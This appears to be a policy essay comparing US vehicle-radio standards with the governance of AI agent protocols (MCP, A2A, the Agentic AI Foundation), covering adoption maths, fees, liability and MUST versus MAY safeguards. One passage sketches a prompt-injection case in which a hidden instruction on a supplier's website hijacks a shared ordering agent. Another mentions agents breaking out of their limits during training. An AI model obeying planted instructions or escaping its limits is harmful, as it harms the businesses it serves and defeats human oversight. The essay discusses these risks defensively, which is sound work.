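Waiting costs more than it first appears, because protection builds up slowly and a late start postpones all of it. With the same 5% replacement rate, add up the share of encounters covered each year. Over the first *T* years, up to 20, the total is about:

0.05² × *T*³ / 3

Over the next 20 years, a mandate that starts now provides the equivalent of 6.7 years of full coverage, while one that starts five years later provides 2.8. To match the earlier mandate, the radio required by the later one would have to prevent 2.4 times as many crashes in each encounter it covers. Over 40 years, it would need to prevent only about 23% more, because both systems spend much of that time at full coverage. Waiting is therefore reasonable for a standard that will last for decades, provided that a mandate is eventually adopted.

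The contest between vehicle radio standards hasn't ended in the US. NHTSA's withdrawal notice doesn't estimate how many more crashes C-V2X would prevent than DSRC, and it already describes a 5G version that might outperform both. *[뉴스줌인]지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야* (정, 2026) reports that South Korea's science ministry is now moving towards that 5G version. A regulator that waits for the best radio may never choose one, because a better one may always be a few years away.

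Early commitment also had a risk. Most new V2X units worldwide now use C-V2X, so a DSRC mandate in 2021 could have left American drivers with a radio that the rest of the market was abandoning. Newer cars would have had to stay compatible with DSRC, perhaps by carrying both radios, for as long as the older cars were on the road.

### Did the delay cost lives?

People who wanted faster deployment of vehicle radios believe the delay did harm. ITS America's president testified to the Senate that the cost of moving too slowly "is measured in lives, time, and money lost" (Chace, 2026, *The Need for Speed*). About 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025. Radio can warn drivers about hazards that cameras and radar often can't detect.

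If NHTSA had kept to its timetable, about a quarter of American cars would have the radio by the end of 2026, and both cars would have it in 6% of encounters. If the government's estimate of 1,321 lives saved a year corresponds to full coverage, the mandate would now be saving roughly 80 lives a year. By 2036, with three-quarters of cars equipped, it would save about 740. Most of the deaths resulting from the delay are therefore still to come, and carmakers could prevent some of them by starting soon. These figures could be too low, because the estimate counted only two kinds of warning, both for junctions, or too high, because it assumes that drivers respond to the warnings and that the messages get past buildings reliably.

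The opposing argument, which the FCC relied on in 2020, is that sensors on each car now do much of what V2X was meant to do. A car with radar and automatic braking protects its owner from the first day, whatever other drivers buy, so coverage grows with *m*, the share of cars equipped, instead of *m*². In April 2024, five months after it gave up on requiring V2X, NHTSA issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking. That rule didn't depend on the FCC or on a choice between radios.

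Chace's testimony partly supports this view. Chace credits driver-assistance systems with clear safety benefits and counts the navigation-app warnings that drivers already receive over the ordinary phone network as V2X. These apps can alert drivers to a parked fire engine or a work zone without a special radio, but they are probably too slow to warn a driver when a car 30 metres ahead brakes suddenly.

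Both sides are probably right about different crashes. Sensors have reduced what V2X can add, so an estimate from 2017 probably overstates the lives a mandate would save today. But V2X is still needed to detect a car hidden behind a building. Before regulators propose another mandate, they should get a current estimate that counts only the crashes a modern car's own sensors would miss.

### What carries over to software protocols

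Protocols for AI agents don't need their own radio spectrum, so no government has to choose which one to allow. Two protocols can run over the same internet connection, and a company can connect them with an adapter, whereas a car needs a second radio to use both DSRC and C-V2X. A split between agent protocols is still a nuisance, but it does less harm than the split between those two vehicle standards.

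Software also changes much faster. Replacing a fleet of cars takes about 20 years, while developers can update many agents within months. Waiting for a better design therefore does less harm, and writing a particular one into law is riskier. MCP's developers removed its sessions in July 2026, 20 months after the protocol's release. If a regulator had required those sessions in 2025, the law would already be delaying the replacement.

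The FCC's 2024 approach of setting performance limits and letting industry choose the version therefore suits software better than NHTSA's 2017 approach. But someone also needs a duty to test whether different companies' products work together safely, which the FCC did not require. Europe's experience also suggests agreeing on credentials separately from message formats. A common way to verify who is responsible for an agent could remain useful even if A2A or MCP loses out to a competitor.

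Agent standards also face the adoption problem, and long delegation chains make it worse. A token that preserves the user's identity works only if every agent in the chain supports it. If a share *m* of agents support it, and companies choose partners without considering whether they do, the token works across a chain of *n* agents with probability *m*ⁿ. With three agents, as in Nora's trip, 50% adoption would protect only 12.5% of chains.

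A driver can't refuse to share the road with cars that have no radio, but a payment company can refuse requests that arrive without the token. If enough travel agents depend on that company, its refusal would work much like a regulator's mandate.

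## Who governs AI agent protocols, and who should?

Eight people decide what goes into the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a committee of eight companies decides what goes into Agent2Agent (A2A). Both protocols belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. No government has to approve the protocols' specifications, and companies can use other protocols.

The Agentic AI Foundation opened on 9 December 2025 with three projects, including MCP, which Anthropic had run until then. A2A, a separate Linux Foundation project since June 2025, joined in August 2026. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reports that the foundation began with fewer than 40 members. By 22 October 2026 it had 305 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

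### What a seat costs

The Agentic AI Foundation offers four levels of membership. The lower prices are for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation.

| Level | Cost | Say in the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000–370,000 | A guaranteed seat on the Governing Board; limited to eight members and sold out |
| Gold | $200,000–220,000 | A share in electing a Gold representative to the board |
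| Silver | $5,000–95,000, depending on the number of employees | Can join and propose working groups |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | No vote |

In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed people from Amazon (the chair), Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic and Bloomberg, with Shopify representing the Gold members. The Gates Foundation took a seat in September, apparently the only one not held by a company. The Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* reports Mazin Gilbert, the Agentic AI Foundation's executive director, as saying that the communities with the most to gain from a technology are often far from where people make the decisions. NIST, the US government's standards agency, joined as an Associate, so it has no vote.

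The Agentic AI Foundation's board sets strategy and the budget. A Technical Committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, reviews projects that want to join. Under the foundation's admission rules, a project needs votes from more than half of the whole committee and then the board's approval. Any four Platinum members can therefore keep a project out by withholding their votes.

None of these fees buys a vote on the text of a specification. On a W3C mailing list, one participant said the foundation looked like a "pay for access model". Cornejo (2025) replied that the W3C, which sets web standards, and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees. The criticism is fair for the board and the Technical Committee, but each protocol has its own rules for deciding what developers must implement.

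### Who can change a specification

Anyone can propose a change to MCP, but the proposal needs a sponsor among the project's maintainers, the people who look after its specification and software. The eight core maintainers then vote on it. Two of them, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, are lead maintainers, who can veto any decision and who appoint and remove the other six.

Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, core maintainers hold their seats as individuals. Clare Liguori, an Amazon engineer who became a core maintainer in April 2026, would keep her seat if she changed jobs, and Amazon couldn't name a replacement. But at least half of the eight core maintainers have worked for Anthropic, OpenAI or Amazon while in the role. One of the eight, Nick Cooper of OpenAI, is also on the foundation's board.

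The six other core maintainers can't remove the veto on their own, because only a lead maintainer can propose a change to the governance rules. A proposed change then needs six of the eight votes and the Linux Foundation's approval. The lead maintainers are expected to explain their reasoning in public, which is some check on how they use the veto.

Eight companies hold the seats on A2A's Technical Steering Committee: Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each appoints one employee and can replace that person. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Governance* requires four members for a meeting and a majority of those present for a decision, so three companies could approve a change. An online vote needs five.

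These rules date from before A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation, and the company seats were meant only for the start-up phase. The committee has to choose a long-term arrangement, which will take effect on 23 December 2026, 18 months after the project launched on 23 June 2025, unless the committee picks another date. The members making this choice benefit from the current arrangement. They could hold elections or give seats to the technical leads of the project's subprojects.

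### Who handles security reports

Someone who finds a flaw in MCP itself reports it privately and keeps it secret while the maintainers fix it. This is common practice because early publicity helps attackers. For A2A, the steering committee sets the reporting policy.

In both projects, the people responsible for a design also judge whether its behaviour counts as a flaw. They may know the design best, but they also have a reason to defend it. The disagreements over A2A's conversation contexts and MCP's launch commands were both about whether a behaviour was intended. Neither project's governance document provides for an independent body to hear appeals. Each project could at least publish rejected reports, with its reasons for rejecting them, after about 90 days, so that companies could decide whether to add their own protections.

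*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes seven working groups at the Agentic AI Foundation, including one on security and privacy. Members at every level can join the groups, which make proposals to the board and the Technical Committee, but Platinum and Gold members chair them. *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026), a June post on the foundation's blog, acknowledged that members who wanted to contribute often couldn't see how to start.

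### What other bodies are doing, and whom it binds

NIST supports industry's work on protocols instead of writing a rival one. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched in February 2026, has three aims: industry-led standards and US leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST invited public comments on security and identity. In October, it published Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a series on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act.

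That month NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, also issued ten practices for handling incidents in which agents break out of their limits during training or testing. They include shutting the activity down, keeping evidence and notifying the government. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes all ten as voluntary, so they don't legally require a company to report such an incident.

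The IETF, which maintains OAuth and many of the internet's other basic standards, lets anyone take part without paying for membership. One IETF draft, *Confidential Agent Messaging* (2026), would add mandatory checks to A2A messages. The receiver would have to reject a message that someone had recorded and sent again, and enforce the purpose for which the sender had shared the information. These checks would be mandatory only for software that follows the draft, which is voluntary. An IETF draft is also a working document that lapses after six months unless someone updates or replaces it.

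*W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards* (Flanagan, 2026) compares the work of the W3C and the IETF on AI and finds less direct duplication than one might expect. ISO, IEEE, the OpenID Foundation and the UN's telecoms agency are also working on parts of the problem. All these bodies' standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them. A bank that requires its suppliers to follow a standard can therefore make it more binding than the body that wrote it could.

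The European Union comes closer to binding rules. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. Companies don't have to use them, but once the EU formally recognises a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching requirements of the Act. These standards mainly cover how developers manage risk, data and security in high-risk AI systems, and include little on how agents exchange messages.

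The EU's Cyber Resilience Act binds companies that sell software in the EU, and its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. A non-profit that looks after open-source software has lighter duties, and regulators can't fine it under the Act. If a flawed MCP library ends up in a commercial product, the product's seller will have to deal with the flaw, even if only the library's maintainers can fix it for everyone.

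Chinese law separates mandatory standards, such as the new one for self-driving cars, from recommended ones, which are voluntary. Even without legal force, China's seven standards on connecting AI agents and its national identity system for agents could become hard to avoid if government offices or the largest online platforms accept only agents that comply.

### The case for company-led foundations

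Companies that run agents learn quickly where a protocol fails and can repair it quickly. The Agentic AI Foundation was under two months old when it launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. Competitors OpenAI and Anthropic built it from OpenAI's software and a community project. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code all supported it by late February. By comparison, the IETF's group on signed web requests is months behind schedule.

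A foundation also makes it harder for one company to take control. Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, argues that shared governance is easy to set up while a project is young and hard to add later, when companies have more to lose. For this reason, the foundation began admitting less mature projects in September. To reach the next stage, a project needs two unrelated organisations using it in production and regular contributions from at least two organisations. If it doesn't apply within a year, the foundation considers closing it.

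Surtani is the foundation's chief technology officer, so the argument also serves the foundation's interest in attracting projects. The argument is still good, but it applies equally to people outside the industry. If customers and independent security researchers are to have a formal role in A2A, giving them one will be easier this month, while the committee is choosing its permanent form, than after the companies are established on it.

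Speed is also less useful for deciding who bears a risk. Engineers can find out in a week whether a message format works, but a missing safeguard may cause no visible harm for years, and the people harmed may not be the companies' customers.

### The case for open standards bodies

The IETF is open to anyone, so a university researcher can object to a rule on the same mailing list as an engineer from Google. Participants look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes, so a company gains less by sending more employees. Every specification the IETF publishes must discuss security, and reviewers who had no part in the design read each one before publication.

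Taking part in an open standards body can mean hundreds of emails and several trips a year. A company can pay for that work and travel, but a volunteer usually can't. Reviewers may also have little experience of running AI agents, and a specification that takes three years to finish could describe a kind of agent that nobody uses anymore.

A foundation could develop a feature quickly, then send the parts that matter between parties that don't know each other, such as identity and permissions, to the IETF for wider review. It could keep changing the rest at its own pace. OAuth would be a natural starting point for the IETF review because MCP and A2A already use it.

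### The case for governments

Governments can impose rules on unwilling companies, and they can pay for things that benefit everyone but that nobody can sell profitably. Alan Chan's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, published by the research organisation GovAI, analyses how much of the infrastructure for agents falls into that category.

Chan expects companies to build most of this infrastructure. People prefer agents they can control, which gives developers a reason to offer spending limits, previews of actions and ways to undo them. Websites want to keep out spam without turning away paying customers, so they have a reason to support systems that identify agents. Chan also points out that private companies championed encrypting web traffic, possibly because users demand more security after high-profile failures.

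Company and customer interests can still diverge. A developer might set the default spending limit too high or hide the undo button. A company that runs both a communication service and its own agents might deliver its own agents' messages faster. It might also stop customers from taking an agent's reputation or message history to a competitor, just as a business can't move its Google Maps profile to Yelp.

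Incentives to reduce risk are weakest when the risk is to the whole system. Suppose hundreds of shops use the same agent to order stock, and an attacker puts a hidden instruction on a supplier's website that hijacks the agent at every shop. Few shops would choose a different agent just because too many others use this one. Chan suggests pooling anonymised data from many companies to spot such failures early, though competitors may be reluctant to share it. Chan also suggests "circuit breakers" that pause agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges pause trading when prices fall sharply.

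Chan finds only one gap that clearly needs a government. If a business wants its agent to prove its identity with an official ID, the government must provide a way to verify it. Otherwise, Chan recommends that public agencies test agents and their infrastructure, and that governments avoid major intervention unless they find evidence of failure. If they do, they could bring companies together to agree on standards, regulate the companies, or set up a public service.

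The caution is sensible, because governments may lack the skills to build this infrastructure and people may not trust what governments build. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the US government itself still had no unified system for establishing the identity of AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

But waiting for evidence works better for some problems than for others. If a company starts favouring its own agents, testers can measure the bias and regulators can respond. A failure that hits thousands of agents in one night gives no such warning. In Chan's own examples from finance, US authorities standardised circuit breakers after the crash of 1987 and created a council to watch for system-wide risks only after the crisis of 2008. Circuit breakers for agents would be worth designing before there is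 proof that companies have failed to provide them.

### Should a safeguard be MUST or MAY?

For example, the proposed token would preserve Nora's identity as her booking passes from agent to agent. A2A could require it (MUST) or make it optional (MAY).

Suppose the travel company handles 100,000 bookings a year and supporting the token costs €5,000 a year. Without the token, thieves misuse a customer's credentials in one booking out of 10,000 and take €800 each time, for a total of €8,000 a year. The travel company covers a quarter of that, and customers and payment companies cover the rest.

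The token saves €3,000 more than it costs, but the travel company won't choose it. By leaving it out, the company saves €5,000 and loses only €2,000. In general, if the safeguard costs *c*, prevents losses of *L*, and the company bears a share *s* of those losses, the safeguard is worth having when *L* > *c*, but the company adopts it voluntarily only when:

*sL* > *c*

Nora and the payment company pay for the difference. Here the travel company would choose the token only if it had to bear more than 62.5% of the losses, so changing who is liable could have the same effect as a MUST.

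A MUST can also cost a small company more than it saves. A smaller travel company with 10,000 bookings would prevent only €800 in losses, but might still spend €5,000, because most of the cost is for engineers. A large competitor would hardly notice that expense. If A2A's official library included the token and cut the cost to €500, the rule would make sense for both companies. The project should therefore build the safeguard into the library before requiring it. It could also limit the rule to requests that involve payments or credentials, which would exempt an agent that only reports the weather.

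| Forum | Who can speak | Who decides | What happens to a company that ignores a MUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Anyone, through the project's public website | Eight companies | Its agent doesn't conform |
| IETF | Anyone, by email or at meetings | Participants, by rough consensus, and a steering group | Its agent doesn't conform |
| Government | Anyone who answers a consultation or lobbies | Legislators or regulators | It breaks the law |

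Nora could speak in any of these forums, but she has probably never heard of A2A. A consumer organisation could speak for her and join the Agentic AI Foundation for free, though without a vote. A seat on A2A's committee would help more, and so would a rule requiring the committee to answer objections in writing before it makes a safeguard optional.

Adding the token as an A2A extension would be easier than changing the core specification. Anyone can propose an extension, although an experimental one needs a maintainer to sponsor it and the steering committee can remove it. An extension is a good way to test a safeguard, but companies can leave it out, so it has the same weakness as a MAY clause.

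Someone also needs to check that companies follow the requirements marked MUST, because a company can break a rule without noticing, as the faulty Agent Cards show. The Linux Foundation has policies on who may use its projects' trademarks, and could reserve the A2A name for software that passes a public test. That would give companies a reason to conform without any new law.

Companies can reasonably decide most of a protocol's rules themselves, because they suffer if messages don't arrive. A rule that burdens one company and benefits others needs wider review, and probably a government to decide who pays when things go wrong.

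### Lock-in and large companies

MCP's licence lets anyone copy the specification and publish a safer version, but few companies would use it unless their partners did too. Suppose a company's agent works with 100 partners, each worth €1,000 a year, and a safer protocol would prevent €50 of losses per partner each year. If the company switched completely, it would come out ahead only if at least 96 partners also switched. If an adapter let it run both protocols for an extra €3,000 a year, 61 would be enough. Adapters therefore weaken lock-in, though each one adds software to maintain.

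Developers also have fewer alternatives than they did. IBM's competing protocol merged into A2A in August 2025, and A2A and MCP now belong to the same foundation. The consolidation saves developers work, and Gilbert told Axios that companies want "the whole stack to be open" and not just a single protocol. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft each have a seat on the foundation's board, on its Technical Committee and on A2A's steering committee, and they sell the cloud services on which many agents run. A customer's agents could use an open protocol while their logs, identities and registry entries work only on one company's cloud.

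Competition law allows rivals to write standards together, within limits. Under the European Commission's guidelines on agreements between competitors, a standard is normally harmless if anyone can take part in writing it, the process is transparent, nobody has to comply, and everyone can get access on fair terms. A MUST in A2A still leaves compliance voluntary because companies can ignore A2A altogether. If A2A's eight committee members agreed to refuse every agent without the identity token, that would look more like a boycott. A payment company acting alone could refuse such agents with much less legal risk.

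Open membership doesn't guarantee a fair result either. In the US, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipe in its code. It failed by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that the steel makers were not immune from competition law just because a private standards body had made the decision. Safety was the stated reason for keeping plastic out, and a large company could use the same reason to support a mandatory protocol requirement that its smaller rivals can't afford.

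### Different rules in different countries

Message formats may stay the same across borders even if governments don't cooperate. Huawei and Ant Group are Gold members of the Agentic AI Foundation, and Huawei uses A2A to connect its phone assistant with apps. Alibaba contributed one of the foundation's ten projects (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). These companies want to sell abroad, so they gain from a common format.

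Identity is more likely to split because it depends on official records and on who can demand them. A French shop may not want to rely on a Chinese ministry to trace the owner of an agent, and a Chinese shop may feel the same about a US company. National ambitions add to the difficulty. NIST's initiative is meant to make agents work together, but another goal is "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

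The European certificate system for cars suggests a way around this. Each country could keep its own identity authority, and shops everywhere could check a shared list of authorities that meet agreed rules. If 30 countries instead negotiated recognition in pairs, they would need 435 agreements. Someone would still have to decide when to remove an authority from the shared list, which would be difficult if a government were misusing its own.

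### When a compliant agent causes harm

A company can follow every rule in A2A and still be liable for what its agent does. Courts in many countries ask whether the company took reasonable care, and treat an industry's usual practice as evidence but not as conclusive. In the US case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their coal barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a radio was cheap and would have prevented the loss.

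A court could apply the same reasoning to an optional safeguard in an agent protocol. If the identity token costs a few cents per booking and would have stopped a theft, its being marked MAY in the specification is a weak defence for leaving it out. Leaving out a safeguard marked MUST would be even harder to defend. The wording of a specification can therefore affect who wins a lawsuit, even though the committee that wrote it has no legal authority.

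The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Developers who supply free software outside any business are exempt, so an injured person would normally claim against a company that sells a product containing an MCP library rather than a volunteer who helped write the library. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost personal data, but not purely financial losses. So if a hijacked agent spends €880 of Nora's money, she will have to rely on payment law or her contract with the company that runs the agent.

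Under the same directive, a company can escape liability if it shows that the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. Following a voluntary specification gives no such protection. If a law required a particular version of A2A and that version was flawed, the companies that followed it could have a defence, and the people it harmed might have nobody to claim against. A law that required a result, such as making every payment traceable to the person who approved it, would leave companies responsible for choosing a design that works.
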